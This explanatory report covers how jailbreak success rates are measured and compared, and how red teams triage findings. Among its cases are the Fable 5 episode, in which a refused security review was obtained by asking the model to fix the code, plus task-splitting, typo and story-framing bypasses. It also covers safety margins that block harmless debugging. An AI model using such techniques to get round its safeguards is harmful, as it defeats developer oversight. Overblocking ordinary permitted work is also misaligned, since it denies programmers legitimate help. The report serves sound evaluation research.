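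An attempt to reproduce a result can also fail because of how the reader rebuilt the attack. When Fang and colleagues used a different model for planning, GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46%, below the 94% it reached with no plan.

### The same attacks under one setup

Even if all the published success rates were accurate, they could not be ranked. In slides for a conference talk, Fang and colleagues give the example of QueryAttack, with a published rate of 82.2%, and Past-Tense, with 88.0%. The two papers used different requests, versions of GPT-4 and procedures, so the difference in rates does not show which attack is stronger.

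Fang and colleagues therefore ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with the same set of requests and the same judge. Each attack's success rate varied widely between models. TAP's published rate on GPT-4o was 94%. The rebuilt version reached 86% on GPT-4o but never succeeded on GPT-5.1. One version of JAIL-CON, another attack that disguises the request, succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, all requests to Qwen3 14B and none to GPT-OSS 120B. A model's average across attacks was an equally poor guide to how well a particular attack would work on it. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest average, at 9%, and half of the attacks never worked on it, but one succeeded 82% of the time.

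TAP was rebuilt successfully but failed to transfer to GPT-5.1, a newer model, so its zero success rate there does not suggest that the original paper was wrong. Reporting the result only as "could not reproduce" would hide the difference between a failed rebuild and a failed transfer.

Even in this common setup, a single method can determine which kind of attack looks better. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's answers averaged 71.5%, and those that try many independent variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with averages of 26.8% and 50.9%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the best way of searching depends on the target. However, the independent-variant group has only five members, and two of them are versions of JAIL-CON, which scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three averaged about 23.5%, so the order would not have reversed without JAIL-CON.

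Each attack also kept the budget from its original paper, so some used far more computation than others. The results are therefore more useful for comparing how one attack performs on different models than for judging which attack is best.

### Rates that MLCommons could not match

MLCommons, an association that develops standard tests for AI systems, had to choose a few attacks to represent a large literature. Maple and colleagues sorted known single-message attacks into eight categories by how they work and took at least one from each. The attacks came from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. For each attack, the team tried a range of documented configurations on about 15 development requests and three models, then tested those with the highest success rates on 264 held-out requests. The team dropped one of the 12 attacks because the automated judge could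 not handle it.

Development and testing were not completely separate. One of the three development models, a small version of Qwen 2.5, was also one of the eight models in the final test, and one attack had used it to write its prompts. The team noticed the overlap only after collecting the answers, and warns that the benchmark may overstate this model's weakness.

Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, though they do not say for which attacks or how many. One reason they offer is that papers define success differently. Some count any response that is not an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require that the response actually fulfill the harmful purpose. Papers that agree on a definition may still use different judges. Some of the attacks were several years old and had first been tested on weaker models, and others had been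 tuned to one model and did not transfer well to the rest.

These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has measured how much each contributes. The old figure was misleading from the start if it relied on a looser definition of success, but it was correct and is now out of date if the newer target model is harder to jailbreak.

A change to the benchmark can easily look like progress in model safety. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) introduced an earlier version in *AILuminate Security*. It measures the "resilience gap", the number of percentage points by which attacks lower a model's rate of acceptable answers. For text models, the average gap was 19.8 points in that version and 7.57 in the new one. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller gap is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

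The choice of models alone could explain much of the fall. The three smaller models in the new version had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old result. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones must have had an average gap of about zero. With five models like the smaller ones and three like the larger ones, the overall average would have been about 13 points.

### When two success rates can be compared

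Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, so to call the new treatment better, the researchers must show that the result extends to other patients. They must also show that three-year survival is an adequate measure of "better", since side effects and cost may matter too. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one would be unfair no matter how many patients were in the trial.

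On one account, two jailbreak success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

To establish what a rate estimates, the tester needs a probabilistic threat model, which defines what counts as success, what population of requests the test set represents, and what conditions the attacker works under, including access, information and resources. The tester must also choose a rule for combining attempts. In the bakery's case, success could mean a true quantity, the population could be the questions a rival baker would ask, and the conditions could be one message per question through the public website. If the rival could send a hundred messages per question, the rate would estimate something different.

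Some published comparisons give one attack more attempts than another. The Generation Exploitation paper reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 answers to each request, eight from each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got only one answer, from its final prompt. The figures therefore do not show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack.

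Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the sampling settings affected success or only the number of attempts did. They collected 49 answers to each of the same 100 requests under each setting. On Llama 2 13B, the average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under nearly every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

The average stayed level because higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had practically none before. Those small chances add up over 49 attempts. On the smaller Llama 2 7B, the single-answer rate rose more clearly with temperature.

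This suggests comparing any jailbreak that gets many attempts against a demanding baseline: sending the plain request just as many times. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 methods. With 50 attempts per request at a temperature of 2.0, Llama 2 7B gave at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

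The 83% is a poor estimate of how often the model gives dangerous help. Many of the 160 requests were harmless, and the judge was the trained classifier that was more lenient than the rubric when Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests. Chu and colleagues used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. The recommendation still holds, because a jailbreak that can't beat repeated plain requests under the same judge and budget has not been shown to add anything.

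Even with matching budgets, a judge can create a difference between two equally safe models. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, attacks on both models truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it makes different mistakes. These error rates fit the example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
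| Failures that it counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Standardising the setup, as *JailbreakBench* and *Jailbreak Foundry* do, removes many causes of false differences, but the judge's error rates can still vary between targets and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these rates separately for each target and each attack.

They also object to comparing success rates across kinds of harm, which researchers often do to show where a model is weakest. Nobody has made the requests in different categories equally difficult, so a model might face a much easier test on adult content than on hate speech. The comparison would make more sense if each set of requests were a fair sample of the harmful requests real users send.

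### What to record, and why researchers often don't

Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because the existing records were not detailed enough to recalculate the old rates. Goel and colleagues say an auditor would need the requests, the scoring rules, the judge's configuration, the hardware and software versions, and a log of every prompt and answer with its time, model version and attack settings. A later researcher could use such a log to recount the successes under a different rule without querying the model again.

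Beyer and colleagues also give guidelines for the tests themselves. Researchers should use larger shared sets of requests and avoid choosing their own subsets. They should compare attacks that use the same resources or reach the same success rate, and report how often a defence refuses harmless requests. They should sample answers the way a deployed model would produce them, use more than one judge, and check by hand that the judges still work on any new attack or defence. About 100 answers would be enough for a basic check.

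Beyer and colleagues also give practical reasons why researchers don't test attacks more rigorously. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single request, so requiring larger tests could exclude university groups with little computing power. A small test can be enough when the effect is large, and they cite one that established very high success rates with only 50 requests. Shared software would make results easier to compare, but researchers often find it inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and maintaining it earns little academic credit. They also acknowledge that other areas of machine learning have advanced quickly with flawed measures.

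The expense of computing is a good reason to use a small sample, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the message format or how the sample was chosen, which take almost no effort to record. Small private subsets can even increase the total computing needed, because every later group has to rerun the older attacks on its own subset before it can make a comparison.

### Whether to publish the prompts

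Chao and colleagues accept that published prompts could be misused, but believe their archive does more good than harm. It makes tests repeatable and gives developers examples for training models to resist attacks. Maple and colleagues see training on published prompts as a threat to the benchmark, because it can improve a model's score without making the model more robust. They withhold the prompts, the code and even the names of the attacks. Authorised reviewers can apply for access, and so far one member organisation has reviewed the attack programs.

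Misuse is the other reason for withholding. A working prompt saves an attacker the effort of developing one, and nobody can take it back after publication. The danger is greater for open models, because their developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. But secrecy also prevents readers of the MLCommons results from finding out which published rates the team failed to match, or checking whether it rebuilt those attacks properly.

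*Jailbreak Foundry* weakens the case for publishing a full description while keeping the code secret. Its agents rebuilt eight attacks from text alone, with success rates not far below the published ones, so an attacker with similar tools could probably do the same. The experiment is weaker evidence about papers that also withhold their templates, because the planning agent had instructions to copy every template it found. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier.

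Readers can assess most of the disputed comparisons without seeing the prompts. For example, they need only the number of answers per request to see that 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG measure different things. Researchers can publish their budgets, settings, definitions of success, judge error rates and verdicts for each request with little risk, which would settle many questions of comparability. An exact rerun requires the prompts. For techniques that still work on current systems, controlled access is a reasonable compromise, provided independent researchers can get it. Goel and colleagues' list of records also includes hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a text. If a tester publishes the hash of each secret prompt at the time of the test, a reviewer who later receives the prompts can confirm that nobody has altered them.

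## How red teams tell a real safeguard failure from a trivial one

A jailbreak can work every time and satisfy a careful judge without giving an attacker anything useful. Before raising an alarm, a red team has to find out what the attacker gained and which safeguard should have prevented it. There is no standard procedure, but six checks cover most of what the team needs to know. The table applies them to a case in which a customer has told the bakery owner that the website assistant revealed how much ginger is in the cake.

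| Check | Evidence needed | What the bakery owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the result repeat? | The exact prompt, model version and settings, and about ten fresh answers | Sends the customer's prompt ten more times |
| Does the developer's policy forbid the behaviour? | A written policy older than the finding | Confirms that the list of secrets includes the amount of ginger |
| Does the plain request already produce it? | Answers to the request without the technique, from as many attempts | Asks directly how much ginger the cake contains |
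| Which safeguard layer failed? | Records of which model answered and what each safeguard did | Looks up whether the filter was on |
| Is the answer correct and usable? | An answer key, a practical test or an expert's opinion | Compares the amount with the recipe card |
| Can weaker models or public sources supply it? | Other models' results on the same task, and a search of public sources | Looks in a cookbook the chain published years ago |

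It makes sense to work down the table in order, because resending a prompt takes minutes and comparing models can take days. Ten fresh answers are usually enough to tell a dependable prompt from a lucky one. A prompt that works half the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least twice in ten independent attempts, while one that works 2% of the time has less than a 2% chance. If all ten attempts fail, the customer may still have been right, because the provider could have changed the safeguards in the meantime. Stored conversations help in such cases. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company requires 30 days' retention of customer data for that model, which allows it to investigate jailbreaks.

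The policy should be written before the finding is made, because a developer could otherwise change what it prohibits to suit the finding. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories for Fable 5's classifiers. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
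| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, installing patches | Allow |

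An answer that breaks no rule may still be dangerous if the policy has a gap. Such an answer is worth reporting, because the developer has to change the policy. If a plain request works as well as the jailbreak, the failure may be more serious than one that requires a jailbreak, because anyone can cause it just by asking.

A jailbreak can also produce correct answers that are of little use because an expert has to pick them out from the wrong ones. Anthropic gives such a jailbreak less weight. If a model lists 20 supposed flaws in a program and only two are real, the attacker still has to do much of an expert's work to find them.

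When red teams compare a jailbroken model's output with other models and public sources, they need to record the date, because the same output can become less useful to attackers over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today gives them nothing new because the flaw is well known and scanners detect it.

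### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A classifier that tries to block only harmful requests will let some harmful ones through. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to also block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this zone the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also makes jailbreaking harder. Suppose the classifier scores every request from 0 to 100 for danger and blocks everything from 30 up, though only requests scoring 60 or more are worth stopping. An attacker finds a technique that lowers any request's score by 20 points. A request that would have scored 45 now scores 25 and gets through, but it was probably harmless. One that would have scored 70 now scores 50, and the classifier still blocks it. If the classifier had only blocked requests from 60 up, the same technique would have let the harmful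 request through.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three classes by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours.

The bakery owner could create a safety margin by having the filter block every answer that contains a weight in grams, even for scones, whose recipe is printed on the flour bag. A customer who tricks the filter into releasing the scone recipe has found a minor jailbreak. A method that extracts the amount of ginger in the secret cake would be a narrow harmful jailbreak, and one that extracts all the chain's secret recipes would be a universal jailbreak.

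The boundaries between the classes are vague. Anthropic gives no threshold like the 75% that FAR.AI's leaderboard required for a universal jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak can do great harm if the one thing it unblocks is dangerous enough, and Anthropic's severity scale allows for this.

A wide margin inconveniences honest users. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, an earlier version of its classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%, and participants in a bug bounty still found one universal jailbreak. Fable 5's margin caused enough trouble in biology that Anthropic narrowed it in August 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%, while work such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. The classifier now triggers on many fewer harmless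 requests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

A prompt that counted as a minor jailbreak in July could therefore have been a permitted request by the end of August. If a developer widens the safety margin by blocking more harmless requests, people have more of them to unblock, so the number of reported jailbreaks may rise even as the model becomes harder to misuse.

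### The Amazon report and the export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners the same day. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found that Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but answered when they asked it to fix the same code. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling reports of software flaws, received the researchers' paper from Anthropic and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then turned the model's output into scripts that tested the patches, which took several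 manual steps.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

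On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

### Checking Amazon's finding

The result is evidently repeatable, because Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and later tested the technique often enough to estimate how well a new classifier blocks it. Anthropic does not give the original success rate. The plain request for a security review had been refused. Moussouris does not specify whether the model or a classifier refused it, but no layer stopped the request for a fix.

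Under Anthropic's policy, finding flaws that other models can find is a low-risk use, while developing exploits is a high-risk use that the classifiers should block. Anthropic reports that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Based on the policy's wording alone, this output looks more like a narrow harmful jailbreak than a minor one. Anthropic still classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to 30 June as minor, and its best argument in this case is the comparison with weaker models.

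The researchers already knew where the flaws were, so they could easily check whether the model had found them. But this also made the test less informative about new flaws, because a model may have read about a published flaw during training, and a planted one may be easier to find than a mistake that professional programmers have overlooked for years. The manual steps also made the answers less useful to anyone hoping to automate an attack.

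Anthropic found that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could also spot these flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had already said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. The lack of a bypass matters because a comparison with jailbroken models would show only that several companies had the same problem.

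These results are strong evidence that the reported answers gave attackers nothing new, but much weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because Amazon's researchers chose every flaw in the comparison. To test the technique, a red team would ask Fable 5 to fix code whose flaws only a model of Mythos's ability can find. If Fable 5 repaired them, an attacker could work back from the patch to the flaw, and the technique would have released what the classifiers were meant to protect. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test.

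### The arguments over withdrawing the model

US officials cared more about the model behind the safeguards than about the particular flaws it had found. One official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if US researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. 张 (2026) reported in *白宫向Anthropic摊牌* that the National Security Agency (NSA) also concluded that there were ways around the safeguards.

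That was a good reason to test the safeguards urgently, but a weaker reason to withdraw the model. Officials felt that Amazon's findings were "proof", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The findings proved that a bypass existed, but not that it led to anything dangerous. The news site Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had.

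Officials also objected to Anthropic's reaction. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior official who called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Another blamed the company's "recklessness", Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

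A source at Anthropic gave Axios a different account, saying the government called at 1 p.m. and allowed 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had provided only verbal evidence. A company can hardly check a finding properly in 90 minutes without the prompts. But Anthropic already had some information, because Amazon had notified it and it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

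Amazon's conduct is easier to defend than some of the coverage implied. It told the developer first, and Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all leading models, including those from other laboratories. Herrera and Nolan could not determine whether Jassy expected export controls. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

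Moussouris denied that the technique was a bypass. Defenders need to ask models to fix flaws, explain them and write tests for the repairs, and in her view Fable 5 had only done this. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, as *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out, so an attacker could learn from the fix much of what the refused review would have revealed. The researchers did get past a real safeguard, but her argument is stronger as a criticism of the original refusal, which blocked work that defenders do every day.

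Moussouris had relevant experience, including a seat on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and she had read the paper. But Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and the administration distrusted her politics, according to a source quoted by Axios. A reviewer whom both sides had accepted before the dispute would have been more useful. In an open letter against the controls, about 100 security professionals named several other models that could do similar code reviews. Their experience with those models supports Anthropic's comparison, although Moussouris wrote that her colleagues in the industry had not yet read the paper.

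The government's specialist testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That wording is Anthropic's, and it doesn't show what CAISI thought of this particular technique. The reported assessment is compatible with the NSA's conclusion, since strong safeguards can still have gaps.

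### What the new classifier changed

By 18 June officials were insisting that Anthropic fix the weakness rather than argue that they had exaggerated it. 张 reports that CAISI and the NSA said they lacked the staff to trace every possible jailbreak of every model, so officials wanted Anthropic to search its leading models for jailbreaks and report them. This division of labour was reasonable, but it would make the government depend on Anthropic's account of what each finding meant.

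Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. *Fable 6 The Return of the King* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

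Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but right that doing so would make the model worse. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable 6 The Return of the King* objects that debugging consists of asking a model to fix code, so a classifier that blocks such requests will inevitably hinder ordinary programmers.

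Anthropic has not said how many harmless requests the classifier blocks, but even a low error rate could affect far more programmers than attackers. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to fix code comes from an attacker, and the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It would block about 500 harmless requests for every request an attacker makes.

The 99% figure also overstates the benefit. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so the new classifier does little to keep them from an attacker. It provides real protection only if the technique would also have worked on flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot, a case Anthropic's published comparison did not cover. The figure also applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and an attacker could look for another.

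Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter, predicted that stricter blocking would drive security companies to Chinese models. *Fable 6 The Return of the King* considers this exaggerated, because many security products don't need a model as capable as Fable 5.

### Pliny's claim and the question of which layer failed

The dispute over Pliny the Liberator's claim began a few days before the export controls and concerned different prompts. Pliny reported using several AI agents together to get answers from Fable 5 about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what was supposedly the model's system prompt, a kind of leak that Anthropic does not try to prevent.

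Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said the answers Fable 5 did give contained only general information that was already public. Pliny counted a jailbreak as successful when the model answered despite its refusals, whereas Anthropic looked for a failure of the classifiers.

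A screenshot of general information about explosives can't show whether the classifier missed something it should have caught or correctly let through a harmless answer. To find out, a tester would have to use the technique on a request whose answer the policy clearly forbids, then check whether the classifier blocked it and which model replied. Anthropic said it had reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Outsiders could not repeat that review because only the company has the records.

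Anthropic's answer is most convincing for subjects that the classifiers cover. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* lists areas such as offensive cybersecurity and biological and chemical misuse, but does not mention psychological manipulation. If no classifier covers a subject, the trained refusal is the main barrier during the conversation. Getting past that refusal would be a real safeguard failure, though the red team would still need to assess how much harm the answer could do.

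### When the developer chooses the comparison

Anthropic wrote the policy, chose the models for comparison and decided that the jailbreak was minor. It also had a lot of money at stake. A company in that position could dismiss almost any finding by pointing to another model that does something similar.

The policy check protects against this less than it seems to. For software flaws, the line between high-risk and low-risk use depends on whether other widely available models can find the flaws, so a developer who overestimates those models will get both checks wrong. Anthropic also published its detailed list of categories only after Fable 5 had returned, so outsiders could not have used it to judge the finding in June, though the list may describe what the classifiers were already meant to do.

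Comparisons between companies can also become circular. Suppose two companies each judge jailbreaks of their own model by comparison with the other's, and both models will explain the same attack. Each company can call its own leak trivial, and neither has a reason to fix it. Jassy's worry about all leading models raises this problem. Comparing models shows how much danger one adds, but not whether the danger was already too high.

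In the Fable 5 case, evidence from outside Anthropic makes it unlikely that the company invented a convenient baseline. The open letter's signers worked for many different companies and named much the same models. Other researchers could also repeat the comparison if they had the code Amazon used, which Pliny's critics could not do with Anthropic's private usage records.

A developer could make such comparisons more credible by publishing the policy and the list of comparison models before launch, and by having someone else run the tests. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. His proposal concerned model risks in general, but the same testers could assess disputed jailbreaks. The list of comparison models would need regular updates,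 as Log4Shell shows, and the record of each decision should include the version used.

### When harmless pieces add up

An attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. VPNCentral lists this among the methods Pliny reportedly used. A red team that checks each answer separately might find every one permitted, or available from a weaker model, and miss what the attacker can do with them together. This matters especially for Fable 5 because Mythos became known for finding several flaws and linking them into a complete attack without human help.

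Small advantages can also compound over a long task. Suppose an attack has five independent steps. A weaker model that completes each step 60% of the time completes the whole attack about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), while a jailbroken model that completes each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack 59% of the time. A tester could still truthfully report that the weaker model "can" do every step, so comparisons should report how often each model succeeds. Anthropic did not do this for the flaws in Amazon's report.

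Almost any attack involves some ordinary programming, so a harmless answer is not suspect just because an attacker could use it. A policy that forbade everything an attack might require would forbid most uses of the model. It is more useful to compare complete attempts at an attack. A red team could give one group of testers the jailbroken model and another group only weaker models and public sources, then have both attempt the same attack on an isolated copy of a system. If the first group succeeds much more often, the jailbreak is serious even if no single answer was serious by itself.

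According to Kahn, Amazon's technique did not unlock Mythos's ability to link flaws into a complete attack. The manual steps Moussouris described suggest that people still had to do much of the linking. But neither account describes a comparison of complete attacks, so both are better evidence about the answers Amazon obtained than about what a patient attacker could have built from many such answers. A classifier that looks at one conversation may miss such an attacker, particularly if the requests come from several accounts. Offline monitoring has a better chance because it can look for patterns across many conversations.

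## How red teams recognise prompts and techniques already known

A red team also has to check whether a prompt or technique has been reported before. Suppose the bakery owner has saved the first successful prompt, which asked for a children's story about a baker who makes the ginger cake, and four more reports arrive. The first customer pasted the saved prompt word for word, which is a copied prompt. The second asked for a bedtime tale about a grandmother baking the same cake, which is a reworded copy. The third got the staff discount code by asking for a children's story about a shopkeeper who types it in, which applies a known technique to a new subject. The fourth asked how much ginger the chain would have to order for 1,000 cakes and divided the answer by 1,000. Nobody at the bakery has seen that before, so the owner records it as a new technique, although it may already be known elsewhere.

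The owner needs to tell these reports apart because they require different fixes. The discount code shows that the story technique puts more than recipes at risk. The order for 1,000 cakes also gets past the filter, because the answer contains none of the quantities on the recipe card.

### Matching the text and matching the technique

Exact matching compares a prompt with saved ones character by character. It needs almost no computing and hardly ever makes a false match, but a single changed letter prevents a match. Small changes can also defeat safety classifiers, which are meant to recognise more than exact wording. *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested 15 of these classifiers and found that simple alterations, such as typos and disguised keywords, could get prompts past most of them.

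Similarity search is more forgiving. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how alike two lists *a* and *b* are is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no neat meanings, but suppose the bakery's have four, which record whether a prompt involves a story, the cake recipe, the discount code and a bulk order. The saved prompt is then (1, 1, 0, 0).

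| Report | Embedding | Exact match | Similarity of the whole prompt | Similarity of the technique alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied prompt | (1, 1, 0, 0) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Reworded copy | (1, 1, 0, 0) | No | 1 | 1 |
| Story about the discount code | (1, 0, 1, 0) | No | 0.5 | 1 |
| Order for 1,000 cakes | (0, 1, 0, 1) | No | 0.5 | 0 |

Searching whole prompts finds the reworded copy but gives the last two reports the same score, because one shares only its technique with the saved prompt and the other shares only its subject. A plain request for the recipe, (0, 1, 0, 0), would score 0.71 against the saved jailbreak, higher than the discount-code story. Comparing only the numbers for the story and the bulk order, as in the last column, avoids this problem.

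Separating the technique from the subject is much harder in real prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) mentions a defence that tries to do this by extracting the "essence" of each known attack and storing it in a searchable database. It reportedly reduced attack success by 20%, with false alarms on about 2% of harmless prompts. A match still does not prove an attack, since the parent who innocently wants a story about ginger cake would score 1 in every column but the first.

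A taxonomy, such as the six families Chu and colleagues used, gives reviewers shared names for techniques. If its categories are too broad, with everything under "indirect requests", the order for 1,000 cakes will look like another use of the story technique. If they are too narrow, with one for every kind of story, the grandmother prompt will look like a new technique.

A person therefore has to decide the doubtful cases, and can do so partly by experiment. The owner could remove the story from the discount-code prompt, and if the assistant then refuses, the prompt needed the story to succeed. A prompt that combines several known techniques is harder to classify. It seems useful to call a combination new only if it succeeds where its parts fail, and to record which parts it contains, because a reviewer who counted every untried combination of FAR.AI's building blocks as new would never run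 out of new techniques.

### Why old prompts still matter

A red team that recognises an old prompt need not investigate it from scratch, but the prompt is still worth keeping. It may work on a model released after it was first reported, or start working again where it had stopped. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that Google's reviewers struggle to reproduce some reports because models differ in their fine-tuning, and an issue can disappear and reappear as the fine-tuning changes.

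A developer may also wrongly believe it has fixed a jailbreak. In December 2026 the Greek news site iGuRu reported a complaint from a security researcher who, with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked the researcher's reports "resolved", but the researcher said they tried one of the jailbreaks again shortly before the company's stock market listing and exactly the same prompts still worked. This is one person's allegation. If it is true, the fix may never have worked, or a later model may have lost it. Either way, resending the saved prompts would have revealed the problem.

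Red teams can keep successful prompts and run them again after every change to the model, its standing instructions or its classifiers, which software engineers call regression testing. To learn what a fix covered, the bakery owner also needs to test variations of the saved prompt. If the saved prompt now fails but seven out of ten reworded copies work, the fix covered only the wording. If the reworded copies fail too but stories about the discount code succeed, the fix covered the recipe but not the technique. The owner should also ask for some ordinary stories about bakers, because a model that refuses every story about bakers would pass all the other tests.

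One failure is not enough to retire a prompt. By the rule of three, a prompt that used to work 5% of the time must fail about 60 times in a row before its owner can be fairly confident that something has changed. The judge's false alarms also add up over a large set of old prompts, so someone has to read the apparent successes before reporting that an old weakness has returned.

The security company F5 (2025) publishes monthly security scores for leading models. In its December 2025 results, GPT‑5.1 was more capable than its predecessor but scored about four points lower on security. F5 suspected that the drop was a side effect of tuning the model to be less wordy, but could not confirm this. F5 also continually adds new techniques to its tests. When researchers published a paper on jailbreaks in verse in November 2025, the company's AI agents found it, extracted the technique and queued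 it for testing within days.

Adding attacks keeps a test relevant but makes scores from different versions harder to compare, as with the MLCommons benchmark. A tester can avoid this by keeping one set of prompts fixed and reporting results on newer prompts separately.

### Public prompts and new ones

Results on a fixed set of prompts gradually become a worse guide to how a model handles other prompts. Once the prompts are public, developers can train models and classifiers on them, which is one reason MLCommons keeps its own prompts secret. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* attributes some defences' failures on new attacks to the narrow range of jailbreaks used to develop them.

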